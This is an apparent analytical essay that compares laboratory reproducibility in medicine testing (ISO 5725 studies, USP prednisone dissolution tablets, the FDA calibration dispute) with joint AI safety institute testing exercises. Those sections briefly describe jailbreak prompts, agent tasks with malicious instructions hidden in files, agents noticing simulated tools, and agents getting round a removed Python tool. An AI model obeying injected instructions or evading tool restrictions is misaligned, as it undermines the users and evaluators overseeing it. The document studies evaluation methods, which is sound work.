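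Some quantities defined by their measurement method have later gained a firmer definition. Several blood tests measure ProGRP, a protein marker for lung cancer. The antibody tests respond to whichever parts of the protein the antibodies bind, while mass spectrometry measures a fragment with a known sequence. Both give valid results, but for different quantities. *From Method-Defined Signals to Reference Measurement Procedures* proposes building reference procedures on mass spectrometry once laboratories have agreed on which quantity to measure.

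Chemists can take that route only because they know what the molecule is. The AI counterpart would be knowing which processes inside a model produce a refusal or a lie. Keller and colleagues list as an open question when a model's hidden activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) can be measured more reliably than its outputs. The argument therefore holds for most behavioural scores today, but it does not show that the limit is permanent.

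Critics can object that this reduces safety to a procedure. If "safe" means "scores above 95 on the agreed protocol", a company that trains its model to pass the protocol has made it safe by definition, and no real-world failure could show that the test was wrong. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) starts from the psychologist Denny Borsboom's view that a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. This view rules out defining safety as a score on the protocol.

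A defender of method-defined scores can accept this and claim only that the score has a definite meaning. The amount of drug that dissolves in 30 minutes is well defined, but it takes separate evidence to show whether it predicts the drug's effect on patients. This seems right, but it means that institutes cannot conclude that a system is safe just because they agree on a protocol.

### Construct validity

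Whether a score reflects the characteristic people take it to reflect is a separate question, which psychologists call construct validity. Suppose every laboratory measured job applicants' heights to the millimetre and reported them as "honesty". The laboratories would agree almost perfectly, but they would not be measuring honesty. Agreement does not reveal a shared flaw, and a common protocol can make one harder to notice because no laboratory gets a different answer.

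*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes several kinds of evidence for validity. A test's tasks should cover the subject, and its scores should agree with other measures of the same thing, differ from measures of different things, and predict what happens outside the test. Researchers have begun to check AI benchmarks in these ways.

Stewart and colleagues tested whether a single tendency to refuse harmful requests could explain models' results on HarmBench, a widely used set of prompts. They had results for 81 models on 398 prompts. If a single tendency were enough, one number per model, together with the properties of each prompt, should predict which prompts the model would pass. They hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The best method that assumed a single tendency had an error score of 0.322 (lower is better). A method that assumed separate tendencies for direct requests,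 requests inside a longer scenario and requests to reproduce copyrighted text had an error score of 0.258. This suggests that the prompts don't all measure the same thing, which is perhaps unsurprising, since about a quarter of them concern copyright. Two models with the same overall score can therefore refuse different requests, a difference that the score doesn't show.

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked whether a harm category such as "fraud" means the same thing in different benchmarks. If it does, the benchmarks' rankings of models on fraud should resemble one another more than a single benchmark's rankings on fraud and on other harms do. Only four of ten harm categories passed. Fraud and adult content did comparatively well, but privacy, political campaigning and hate did not. Agreeing on a protocol may therefore be most useful for concrete harms, where different benchmarks already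 appear to measure roughly the same thing.

Safety scores can also measure the wrong characteristic. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) recounts earlier research showing that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability. A new model's higher safety score may therefore partly reflect greater capability.

### The case for a measurement science of AI

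Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019), in *Metrology for AI*, argued that a benchmark is an instrument and that its users should report its precision, as they would for a micrometer. Their example was a set of 353 word pairs whose similarity people had rated from 0 to 10. Researchers had used the average ratings to rank programs, although raters often disagreed by several points. When Welty and colleagues compared four programs with each rater separately, they found no statistically significant difference between any two. However, their test treated the same raters as different people for each program, so it could have missed a small but consistent advantage.

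Welty and colleagues also collected the ratings again. The new averages correlated well with the old (0.87), and the four programs ranked in the same order, but the ratings of some pairs had changed greatly. The rating for "Arafat" and "peace" fell from 6.73 to 1.19, probably because the news no longer linked them as often. The instrument had drifted even though nobody had edited the list of words. Welty and colleagues found no definition of validity in metrology, so they borrowed the idea from psychometrics, the science of measuring mental traits.

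*Benchmarks as Microscopes* (2024) called for a separate discipline of "model metrology". Perrier argues that the mathematical tools of engineering risk analysis need quantities with known scales, which AI evaluation rarely provides. Perrier proposes combining metrology for the hardware with psychometrics for behaviour. The proposal is an outline, and Perrier acknowledges serious obstacles. For example, some systems change while they are being measured, and some models beat each other on different tasks, so they cannot be ranked in a single order.

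Governments have a more practical interest in measurement. *The Singapore Consensus* points out that better metrology would reduce the need for large safety margins, but it finds that current tests measure abstract concepts such as deception poorly. Keller and colleagues ask how evaluators can separate a model's worst-case behaviour from its average behaviour, and how well pre-release tests predict behaviour after release. These questions concern validity as much as precision, so calibration alone will not answer them.

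National measurement institutes could do this work. NPL's *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning* points to their experience with uncertainty, standard datasets and independent testing. It also concedes that metrological rigour can make fast work difficult, that continuing certification of AI products is probably outside their remit, and that most lack in-house expertise on AI's social effects. The UK government has given NPL a four-year contract, worth £10.5 million before tax, to run the Centre for AI Measurement from April 2026 (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *Centre for AI Measurement*, 2026). The contract covers research on evaluation methods and help for companies that develop testing tools, but does not mention a reference model or a certified set of tasks.

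### What theory cannot settle

It follows from definitions alone that two institutes need the same protocol before they can compare refusal rates. Only trials can show how closely the institutes will agree once they have it, or whether a frozen model will respond to a faulty set-up as a new one does. To find out whether a high refusal rate before release means less harm afterwards, evaluators will need records of what models do in use.

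Other choices are policy decisions, such as which requests a model should refuse and how much uncertainty is acceptable. If a regulator required a refusal rate of at least 95% and an institute reported 96%, plus or minus 2 points, even perfect traceability would not determine whether the regulator should approve the model.

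## Studies comparing laboratories that test medicines and physical quantities

For decades, medicine testers and measurement institutes have run trials that compare laboratories. In a collaborative study, many laboratories test the same material by the same method. A statistician then works out how much of the variation in the results comes from scatter within each laboratory and how much from differences between laboratories.

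### Two kinds of scatter

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes the usual method in a standard numbered 5725. In the basic design, which ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2025) describes, every laboratory tests the same material the same number of times, and each laboratory makes its own measurements under repeatability conditions. The central formula is

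reproducibility variance = repeatability variance + between-laboratory variance,

where a variance is the square of a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread.

Suppose 20 laboratories each test a material four times. Within a typical laboratory the results have a standard deviation of 2 units, so the repeatability variance is 4. The laboratories' averages have a standard deviation of 3 units, so their variance is 9. Even if the laboratories were identical, their averages of four results would differ by chance, with a variance of 4 / 4 = 1. The between-laboratory variance is therefore 9 − 1 = 8. Adding the repeatability variance gives a reproducibility variance of 8 + 4 = 12, or a standard deviation of about 3.5 units. This is the relevant figure for a customer who sends one sample to one laboratory, although the laboratory's own repeat tests would show a standard deviation of only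 about 2 units.

Repeating the test reduces only the repeatability part. If each laboratory ran it 400 times, their averages would still differ by about 2.8 units, the square root of 8. Similarly, an AI institute with an unusual set-up could not remove the resulting difference by running its test more times.

The material that laboratories test in a comparison should be uniform. If it is not, ISO allows differences between samples to count as part of the scatter in the results. A tablet dissolves only once, so no laboratory can repeat a dissolution test on the same tablet, and differences between tablets look like poor repeatability.

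### Proficiency tests and key comparisons

A collaborative study evaluates a method or gives a sample its value. A proficiency test grades the laboratories instead. The organiser sends each laboratory a sample, usually lets it use its routine method, and compares its result with an assigned value. A common score is

z = (laboratory's result − assigned value) / allowed standard deviation.

If the assigned value is 50 and the allowed standard deviation is 2, a laboratory that reports 53 scores 1.5. Organisers commonly accept scores between -2 and 2 and treat scores of 3 or more in either direction as a sign that something is wrong. They need the bad results because the exercise is meant to find weak laboratories, whereas the organiser of a collaborative study may exclude a laboratory that broke the protocol.

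National measurement institutes check one another through key comparisons. Each institute measures the same object, or portions of the same material, and reports a value with its uncertainty. The organisers choose a reference value, often calculated from the participants' own results, and publish each institute's difference from it. There is no pass mark, but the other institutes can see when one has understated its uncertainty, for example by claiming 0.1% when its value is 0.5% from a well-established reference value.

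### A tablet that tests the apparatus

Studies comparing laboratories happen occasionally and involve a limited number of them. USP also sells the object that the laboratories all test, so any laboratory can use it for routine checks.

A swallowed tablet has to release its drug before the body can absorb it, so pharmacopoeias test how much of the drug dissolves in a set time. The equipment is usually a row of six or more round-bottomed, one-litre glass vessels held at body temperature. In Apparatus 1, the tablet sits in a small rotating basket. In Apparatus 2, it lies at the bottom of the vessel under a rotating paddle. The basket became USP's first official dissolution method in 1970, according to the International Pharmaceutical Federation (FIP).

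Small faults can change the result. Gas dissolved in the water may form bubbles around the tablet, and vibration from a nearby machine stirs the liquid. A misshapen vessel or an off-centre shaft alters the flow. The liquid directly beneath the paddle hardly moves, so where the tablet lands also affects the result.

USP therefore sells tablets of the steroid prednisone whose release of the drug is sensitive to such faults. For Lot P1I300, USP (2010) recommends heating the water to about 45 °C and filtering it under vacuum to remove gas. The analyst puts half a litre in each vessel, adds one tablet and runs the apparatus at 50 revolutions a minute. After 30 minutes, the analyst draws off some liquid, filters it and compares its absorption of ultraviolet light with that of a prednisone solution of known strength. Each tablet contains 10 milligrams, so a result of 35% means 3.5 milligrams have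 dissolved.

Most reference standards have an assigned value for their content, but the assigned value of USP Prednisone Tablets is an acceptance range from a collaborative study (Wailes and Koch, 2010, *Notice to Purchasers of USP Prednisone Tablets Lot P1I300 Concerning Relabeling*). Manufacturers, buyers and government laboratories can all use the tablets to check whether their results are comparable with the study's (USP, 2006). Failing the test means only that a laboratory's results differ from those of the laboratories in the study. According to USP, the cause could be the equipment, the procedure, the analyst or the surroundings, and the test is not designed to identify which.

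### How each lot gets its limits

Each lot dissolves slightly differently, so USP sets new limits for each one. For Lot P1I300, released in March 2010, 25 collaborators supplied data for the basket and 31 for the paddle.

USP also changed the criteria for passing. Previously, every tablet had to fall within a wide range (37% to 70% for the paddle). Six results of 40, 45, 50, 55, 60 and 68 would have passed, although a machine is hard to trust if its results vary this much for near-identical tablets. Under the new rules, a laboratory with a six-vessel machine normally tests two sets of six tablets and has to meet limits on the geometric mean and the coefficient of variation (CV). The geometric mean is an average taken on a logarithmic scale and converted back, used because the results fit a bell curve better on that scale. The CV is the scatter as a percentage of the average.

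For Lot P1I300, the geometric mean had to be between 56% and 75% with the basket and between 25% and 41% with the paddle. The CV could be at most 10% with the basket and 6.8% with the paddle. The six results above have a CV of nearly 20%, so they would now fail on scatter alone. A laboratory could also choose in advance to stop after one set of tablets if that set met stricter limits, which for the paddle were a geometric mean between 27% and 38% and a CV of at most 5.1%.

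Wailes and Koch explained that Lot P1I300 came from the same manufacturing batch as Lot P0E203, which had a paddle range of 37% to 70%. The middle of the range moved from about 53% for P0E203 to 33% for P1I300. The two ranges are not directly comparable, because the old one applied to single tablets and the new one to an average. However, the study for P1I300 found that paddle results fell over time, which may explain part of the shift.

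Hauck, Li and colleagues (2013) published the calculations for the next lot, Q0H398, in *Establishing Acceptance Limits for Dissolution Performance Verification*. They sent tablets to 24 laboratories, and 21 in 11 countries returned results. Each laboratory tested four blinded samples, two from the new lot and two from the old. The researchers excluded four laboratories from the analysis. Two had not removed gas from the water as instructed, one had made an error with its standard solution, and one had checked its machine only mechanically, not with tablets, in the previous six months.

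Hauck and colleagues add a third source of scatter, differences between runs in the same laboratory, to the two in ISO's basic formula.

| Source of scatter (as a CV) | Basket | Paddle |
|---|---|---|
| Between laboratories | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Between runs in one laboratory | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| Within one run | 8.0% | 4.8% |

For a single tablet in the paddle apparatus, the total is about

√(6.3² + 1.8² + 4.8²) = √66 ≈ 8.1%,

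and differences between laboratories account for 60% of the variance. For the basket the total is about 10.4%, and 59% of the variance arises within single runs. Averaging 12 tablets cuts the paddle's within-run scatter from 4.8% to 1.4% but leaves the 6.3% between laboratories untouched. The limits for the average therefore have to stay fairly wide.

Hauck and colleagues set those limits about two standard deviations either side of the study's average, so roughly one in twenty laboratories that performed as well as those in the study would fail by chance. They then adjusted the paddle limits for ageing, because paddle results were falling by about 5% of their value each year. They used the lower limit expected at the lot's expiry and the upper limit for its release date, which gave a final paddle range of 26% to 38%.

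This procedure is partly circular. The study counted only laboratories that had recently passed the test with the previous lot, so the new range describes laboratories whose results already fit the previous range. USP has a good reason for this rule, since results from careless laboratories would make the limits too wide for any laboratory to fail. But the study could not show whether laboratories that rely on mechanical checks alone do worse, because it excluded the one laboratory that had relied on them alone. That question was at the centre of a long dispute between USP and FDA scientists.

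### The case against the tablets

Before 1978, laboratories had only minimal mechanical standards for their apparatus. That year, USP introduced two tablets from drug companies, a 50-milligram prednisone tablet and a salicylic acid tablet. In 1999 it replaced the prednisone tablet with a 10-milligram one made at the University of Maryland, but the new tablets soon changed. *USP Revises Acceptance Range for Prednisone Calibrator Tablets*, in Dissolution Technologies, reports that by December 2000 machines were failing because paddle results were too low and basket results too high, and that USP revised the limits. The failures seemed more common in newer machines, which had not been part of the original study.

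In draft guidance in 2007, the FDA proposed that companies could use rigorous mechanical calibration instead of tablets. It pointed out that USP's tablets drifted, whereas a commercial prednisone tablet had stayed stable through about 20 years of use in its own laboratory. It also objected to the wide ranges, such as 47% to 82% for Lot P0E203 in the basket. A badly adjusted machine could still produce a result within such a range. In a joint study with industry, FDA scientists had also found that the salicylic acid tablets barely responded when someone disturbed the apparatus, so passing with them proved little.

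In mechanical calibration, an analyst measures the machine directly, including its alignment, speed and temperature. For example, the standards organisation ASTM (2020) describes checking a shaft for wobble by holding a gauge against it, about 2 centimetres above the paddle or basket, while it turns. If the shaft wobbles too much, the analyst knows what to repair, which a failed tablet test would not reveal. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Qualification of Basket and Paddle Dissolution Apparatus* (2007) had already concluded that a machine meeting its mechanical specifications needs no further calibration with tablets.

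The FDA's scientists also had experimental evidence. In *Gauge repeatability and reproducibility for accessing variability during dissolution testing*, Gao, Moore and colleagues (2007) used a 10-milligram prednisone tablet to find sources of variation in paddle results. The FDA later cited this work as showing that much of the variation came from differences in how well the six vessels were centred. An analyst can measure and correct centring without a tablet, but the tablets had responded to the fault, as USP wanted them to.

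### USP's reply

USP's staff answered in June 2008 with *Variability of USP Lot P Prednisone Reference Standard Tablets* (Hauck, Deng and colleagues, 2008), which drew on five studies of that lot. They reasoned that the scatter in any one laboratory's results includes the variation between tablets, so the tablets cannot vary more than the results from the laboratories with the least scatter.

In one study, two analysts at a single laboratory tested USP's tablets and two commercial medicines on three paddle machines. The CV within runs was 3.6% for USP's tablets, 12.8% for the diabetes drug metformin and 13.9% for the stomach drug ranitidine. In another study, one machine gave unusually scattered results until the analysts swapped its glass vessels with another machine's, which showed that the vessels had caused the scatter. In a study of 28 laboratories, the median CV with the paddle was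 6.5%, but many laboratories exceeded 10% with one apparatus or the other. Since all the laboratories had tablets from the same lot, Hauck, Deng and colleagues attributed the excess variation to the laboratories.

This is a good argument about the paddle, even though all six of its authors worked for the organisation that sells the tablets. The later figures for Lot Q0H398 support it, because most of the variance with the paddle was between laboratories. Jamil found a similar pattern for other drugs in *Sources of dissolution variability into biorelevant media*, where the testing location contributed most to the variance for ibuprofen and ketoconazole and the individual tablet contributed least. But low scatter does not answer the complaint about drift, because if every tablet in a lot changes by the same amount, a laboratory's results can be consistent but too low.

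USP's case is also weaker for the basket, where most of the variance arose within runs. That scatter could have come from the tablets, the vessels or the chemical analysis, and the study could not separate them. Stronger evidence came when USP redesigned the tablet. Users had reported that the old one sometimes floated to the top of the basket. The new one is heavier (350 milligrams instead of 222) and nearly round, so it settles more consistently. These are the single-stage limits for six-vessel machines:

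| Lot | Basket mean | Basket CV | Paddle mean | Paddle CV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1I300, old tablet | 56–75% | 10% | 25–41% | 6.8% |
| Q0H398, old tablet | 54–72% | 12% | 26–38% | 6.7% |
| A later lot of the old tablet | 47–76% | 16% | 27–37% | 8.3% |
| F161Y0, new tablet | 81–92% | 4.6% | 46–59% | 6.2% |
| R182R0, new tablet | 81–94% | 4.4% | 45–57% | 5.4% |

The basket's CV limit fell from 16% to 4.6% with the first lot of the new tablet (USP, 2018). Part of that fall occurred because the new tablet dissolves further, so the same scatter is a smaller percentage of a larger average. But the permitted scatter also fell by more than half when measured in percentage points of drug dissolved, from about 10 to 4. The critics seem to have been largely right about the old tablet in the basket, and USP largely right about the paddle, where the limit changed much less.

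USP's developers tested each candidate tablet in a well-adjusted machine, in water that still contained gas, and in a machine set to the edge of the permitted tolerances. They wanted a tablet that gave consistent results in a good machine and clearly different ones in a poorly adjusted machine, without being too sensitive to gas. An AI institute could choose a reference model similarly, by deliberately misconfiguring its own set-up and checking that the model's score changes.

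### How practice stands now

In its guidance *The Use of Mechanical Calibration of Dissolution Apparatus 1 and 2* (2010), the FDA accepts two ways to calibrate dissolution apparatus. A company can follow USP's procedure, which combines mechanical checks with tablets, or use a stricter mechanical procedure without tablets. The FDA considers tablets alone insufficient because their variation adds uncertainty and a failed test gives no reliable basis for adjusting the machine. With either procedure, companies should also control vibration, vessel shape and dissolved gas. The FDA's own laboratory measures dissolved gas with a meter. The FDA still lists this guidance as final.

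USP has kept the tablets in its official chapter on dissolution and recommends testing with them every six months. It maintains that mechanical calibration alone cannot show that the whole system works, since faults may interact or come from something nobody thought to measure. The study of Lot P1I300 gives this some support, because its tablets responded to dissolved gas and vessel dimensions, which mechanical calibration did not then cover. USP did drop the salicylic acid tablets, announcing that it would stop using them for this purpose in December 2009. Its current guideline, USP (2023), covers both mechanical calibration and the tablet test. The certificate for Lot R182R0, USP's *Dissolution Performance Verification Standard* (2023), still uses the two-part limits from 2010, although the tablet has changed.

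USP has no suitable test tablet for two less common machines: Apparatus 3, which moves the medicine up and down, and Apparatus 4, which pumps liquid past it. *New USP Stimuli Articles on Dissolution Testing*, a 2026 trade report, describes proposed mechanical checks for both. USP is looking for products that could serve as test tablets, but in the meantime it relies on the mechanical approach, which it considers insufficient for the basket and the paddle.

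### Agreement and shared mistakes

If every laboratory makes the same mistake, the between-laboratory variance does not increase, so a collaborative study cannot detect the mistake. ISO therefore separates precision, the agreement between results, from trueness, the closeness of their long-run average to a true or accepted value. The basic study estimates only precision. Checking trueness requires a reference value that does not depend on practices the participants share.

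The prednisone tablets have no such value, because the amount that dissolves depends on the procedure. The accepted range is whatever the chosen laboratories obtained, so any quirk they all share becomes part of the standard. This does little harm if a manufacturer only wants to know whether this year's batch behaves like last year's, but it matters more if the test is meant to separate good medicine from bad. At a 2023 webinar, an audience member asked whether USP had shown a correlation between failures with the new tablet and failures of commercial batches. USP had not, but it planned to study the question.

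Key comparisons can provide stronger evidence when the institutes use methods as different as mass balance and NMR, provided that the methods do not share a faulty reference material. If several AI institutes scored a model with the same judge model, their results would lack this independence because the judge's errors could affect all of them.

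## Joint tests of the same AI model by several safety institutes

AI safety institutes have compared their results far less often than medicine testers have. Their international network has published three joint exercises, held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The institutes mainly wanted to learn how to test together, and they warned against treating the scores as judgments of the models. But for examining how well institutes agree, the exercises are the closest AI equivalent to USP's studies of its prednisone tablets.

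### Three institutes and one model

In the November 2024 pilot, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Meta's large language model Llama 3.1 405B. Anyone can download the model, so the three institutes could test the same one, much as laboratories test tablets from the same lot. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes how the teams met every week and recorded their settings.

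One test was GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples before each question and had it reason step by step. Singapore's institute measured an accuracy of 89.9%, the UK's 94.8% and the US's 96.4%.

The institutes then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the program that extracted the final answer from the model's reply and to the limit on the reply's length. A model can solve a problem but get no credit if it reaches the limit before stating the answer, or if the program extracts the wrong number. After the corrections, Singapore's result rose to 96.2%.

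The average of the original three results is 93.7%, so the standard deviation between institutes was

√[((89.9 − 93.7)² + (94.8 − 93.7)² + (96.4 − 93.7)²) / 2] ≈ 3.4 percentage points.

With Singapore's corrected result, it falls to 0.9. Both figures include some scatter within each institute. ISO's formula subtracts this scatter, but estimating it requires repeat runs, which the pilot did not publish.

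Three laboratories are too few to estimate a standard deviation precisely. If institutes' results follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the calculated value to more than six times it, or roughly 1.8 to 21 points before the correction and 0.5 to 5.5 after it. With 31 laboratories, the number that supplied paddle data for USP's Lot P1I300, the interval would run from only 0.8 to 1.3 times the calculated value. These three institutes also led the exercise and talked every week, so results from institutes working alone might differ more.

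Singapore corrected its result after seeing the others, so the smaller figure also doesn't predict how well the institutes would agree next time. The researchers in USP's tablet study excluded results from laboratories that made mistakes. Debugging until the results agree is a good way to find a fault in one set-up, but it can miss a fault that all the set-ups share. The institutes suggested registering their methods before future tests.

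Even so, the pilot shows one advantage that AI testers have over pharmacists. A pharmacist can't tell from a failed tablet test whether the vessel, the water or the analyst was at fault. The institutes had a complete record of what the model wrote, so they could find the cause by reading it.

A gap remained after the debugging. The US and Singapore had used the same eight worked examples, and their scores were 0.2 points apart. The UK had used different examples and scored at least 1.4 points below both. The difference in examples may explain the gap, although one comparison can't show that it does. The gap is only a few points because the model got nearly everything right, but the UK recorded errors on 5.2% of the problems and the US on 3.6%, so the UK's error count was over 40% higher.

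### What happens when the prompt is left open

The second test, SQuAD2.0, consists of questions about short passages, which don't always contain the answer. Its F1 score gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one. The institutes followed the same broad strategy but deliberately wrote different prompts.

| Institute | Worked examples | Step-by-step reasoning | Instructions | F1 score |
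|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | None | No | Basic | 73.3 |
| Singapore | Four | No | Basic | 77.5 |
| US | None | Yes | Detailed | 82.7 |

The standard deviation is 4.7 points, which roughly indicates how much scores can spread when a protocol specifies the questions but not the prompt. It does not measure reproducibility, because the methods differed.

The institutes' margins of error did not reflect this spread. The UK reported plus or minus 0.4 and the US plus or minus 0.3, yet their scores were 9.4 points apart. Singapore reported no margin. Margins that small can describe chance variation under one set-up, but they leave out the effect of the choice of set-up, which was much larger here. A government that saw only one of these scores would have thought it far more precise than it was.

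Results from the third test, a set of questions in fourteen languages, cannot be compared because only the US ran it. None of the three tests measured a dangerous behaviour with a disputed definition of success. Each GSM8K problem has a single correct number as its answer, so the institutes probably agreed more easily on it than they would on a safety score.

### Ten languages, mostly one laboratory

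The February 2025 exercise was much larger and tested safeguards. *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages with more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safeguards). On average, human annotators accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's.

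Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan repeated them in Japanese and Australia in Mandarin, with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. These repeats could have shown how much the environment matters, but Vij and colleagues give no figure in their methodological findings for how closely the results matched Singapore's. Singapore also ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests twice and considered the runs consistent enough, but the main results come from a single run per language.

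Translation also made the test material less uniform. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, while the Malay version used a more innocent-sounding word that means "copy". Another prompt concerned T. S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*. The Canadian team, which assessed the Cantonese responses, pointed out that the poem's copyright had expired in Canada, so the prompt no longer tested for a copyright violation there.

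Annotators also judged similar answers differently. English and French annotators saw similar answers about how someone might disable copyright protection. The English annotator thought the answer too vague to act on, and the French annotator disagreed. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses, which leaves up to a fifth attributable to differences in scoring. Some of the Korean reviewers changed their minds when they assessed the same response again.

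The exercise also had a cybersecurity strand. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) names the UK as a leader of the exercise alongside Singapore and Japan.

### When judge models and people disagree

Human annotation is slow, so institutes would like to use judge models. In the second exercise, the judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin at 10.6%. The judge often accepted responses that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information.

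In Japan's results, these errors did not cancel out. For one model, human annotators marked 81 of 400 responses unacceptable, while the judge flagged 41 of those and no others. The model's unacceptable rate was therefore about 20% according to the annotators and 10% according to the judge. For the other model, the annotators found 30 unacceptable responses and the judge flagged only 11 of them. Running more prompts would not remove this error, because the judge undercounted unacceptable responses for both models.

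The true disagreement may have been larger, because Japan's annotators could see the judge's verdict and the model's name while they worked, and this could have influenced them. In the next exercise, the institutes kept the verdicts off the main annotation sheet.

That exercise, in July 2025, tested agents, which are models that can take actions with tools such as email or a file reader. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Two models acted as agents and two others as judges. Some tasks asked the agent to do something harmful. Others made an ordinary request but hid a malicious instruction in a file the agent would read, or left out details a careful agent would ask about. The tools were simulated, and some agents noticed this.

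Annotators passed an average of about 46% of one agent's attempts and 23% of the other's, with one run per language. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 46% has a standard uncertainty of about 4 points from task sampling alone, so small differences between languages mean little.

The judges did worse than in the second exercise, although the models and tasks also differed. On average, one judge disagreed with the annotators on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%, according to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*. The rates varied by language, from 15% to 36% for the first judge and from 23% to 41% for the second. The judges were usually too lenient. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money out of stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as harmless. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the annotators.

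In Japan's analysis, the choice of scorer determined which agent looked safer on one group of ordinary English tasks that an agent could handle unsafely. Annotators passed the first agent 68% of the time and the second 28%, while a judge passed them 68% and 72% of the time. The group of tasks was small, but the result is consistent with the large differences between scorers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell found.

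Human annotation is not a perfect reference either. Some annotators gave a pass or a fail where others chose "not applicable". The first agent's overall pass rate in English is 57% in the Canadian team's analysis and about 60% in the French and Korean teams' analyses. The different treatment of unclear cases might explain the gap.

The pass rate also mixed safety with competence. An agent could fail a harmless task because it could not use the tool, or pass a task containing a hidden malicious instruction because it was unable to follow that instruction. The Canadian team suspected that such passes were why the agents sometimes did better in Farsi than in English, and expected the agents to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improved.

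### A cyber test with three institutes

The other strand of the July exercise, the cyber evaluations, came closer to a shared experiment. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) identifies the EU's AI Office as one of three members that ran them. The others were the UK and Australia.

The institutes tested two open models, labelled E and F, on two sets of hacking challenges. Cybench contains 40 professional-level challenges, and Intercode contains 79 generally easier ones. In the baseline, each agent had ten attempts at every challenge, a budget of 2.5 million tokens (pieces of text), and tools for running commands and Python programs. The temperature, a setting that controls randomness, was 0.7. The institutes then changed one setting at a time.

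To separate the effects of these changes, Seah and colleagues used HiBayES, a statistical framework from the UK institute. It fits a hierarchical model, which groups related data in levels, here individual tasks within each benchmark. In outline, the equation is

log-odds of success = average + benchmark + task + AI model + temperature + prompt + tools + token limit + (AI model × temperature).

The log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Adding 1 to the log-odds raises a 50% chance to about 73%. The last term lets temperature affect the two AI models differently. The method starts by assuming that each setting probably has little effect, then revises that assumption using the data. It also allows a task's ten results to vary more than ten tosses of the same biased coin would.

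The choice of benchmark had by far the largest effect. In one set of runs, Model E succeeded in 67.5% of attempts on Intercode and 10.5% on Cybench, while Model F succeeded in 56.5% and 8.2%. Model E tended to do better overall, but the two models' uncertainty ranges overlapped slightly. Changing the prompt or removing one tool had no significant effect.

That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the institutes tried only two changes to the prompt and two to the tools, and the uncertainties were wide. One prompt lowered Model F's average on Intercode from 56.5% to 50.8%, a difference about as large as the one that led the institutes in the pilot to look for bugs. Agents can also behave differently without a change in score. When the institutes took away the Python tool, the agents found other ways to run Python, but they used many times more tokens on Intercode.

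Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39% as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's hardly changed. Seah and colleagues' list of key findings and UK AISI's summary both swap the two models, but the detailed results indicate that Model E's score was the one that fell. Model F's score probably stayed steady because its other settings stopped it from choosing very improbable words. A protocol that fixed only the temperature would therefore not have given the two models equivalent conditions.

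Repeated attempts often gave different results even when nothing had changed. Model E solved 39 of the 79 Intercode tasks (49%) on some attempts and failed them on others, and Model F did so on 45 (57%). Suppose Model F had an even chance on each of those 45 tasks and always got the same result on the rest. Its score on a single run would then have a standard deviation of

√(45 × 0.5 × 0.5) / 79 ≈ 4.2 percentage points.

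Scatter is greatest when the agent has an even chance of solving each task, so the real figure would be somewhat lower. Averaging ten attempts would reduce 4.2 points to 1.3, though in practice Seah and colleagues found little benefit beyond about five. They also suggested counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeds. That may suit a hacker who needs to get in only once, but a task solved once in ten attempts would then score 100% instead of the 10% it gets from averaging.

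The token budget mattered less than expected. Model E ran out of tokens on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the budget hardly helped because the model tended to repeat plans that had already failed. Seah and colleagues caution that a more capable model might use the extra tokens well.

Some attempts failed because of faults in the tests. A keyword search found signs of trouble with the practice machines in 13% of Model E's failed Intercode attempts and 40% of Model F's. The instructions for one task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. A check like a pharmacopoeia's system suitability test, such as confirming beforehand that someone can solve each task in the actual set-up, would catch many of these problems.

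### Were these collaborative studies?

Several institutes took part in every exercise, but that does not mean that several institutes measured the same thing.

| Test | Who ran the model |
|---|---|
| Pilot: maths and reading | US, UK and Singapore |
| Pilot: fourteen languages | US |
| Second exercise: safeguards in ten languages | Singapore, with repeats by Japan in Japanese and Australia in Mandarin |
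| Third exercise: fraud and leaks | Singapore, with variations by France and South Korea |
| Third exercise: hacking | UK, EU AI Office and Australia |

Only the pilot's maths and reading tests produced published scores from different institutes for the same model and questions. In the fraud and leaks strand, only Singapore ran the main tests. France used a different model and judge prompt, and South Korea varied the temperature and model size. The French and South Korean experiments were useful, but they don't show whether another institute would have got Singapore's results.

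The cyber strand had enough institutes for a small collaborative study, but the published analysis did not treat it as one. Each institute varied different settings, and Seah and colleagues' preferred equation has no term for the institute that ran the test, so it cannot estimate the between-laboratory variance. A difference caused by one institute's computers could be mistaken for an effect of the setting that institute was varying.

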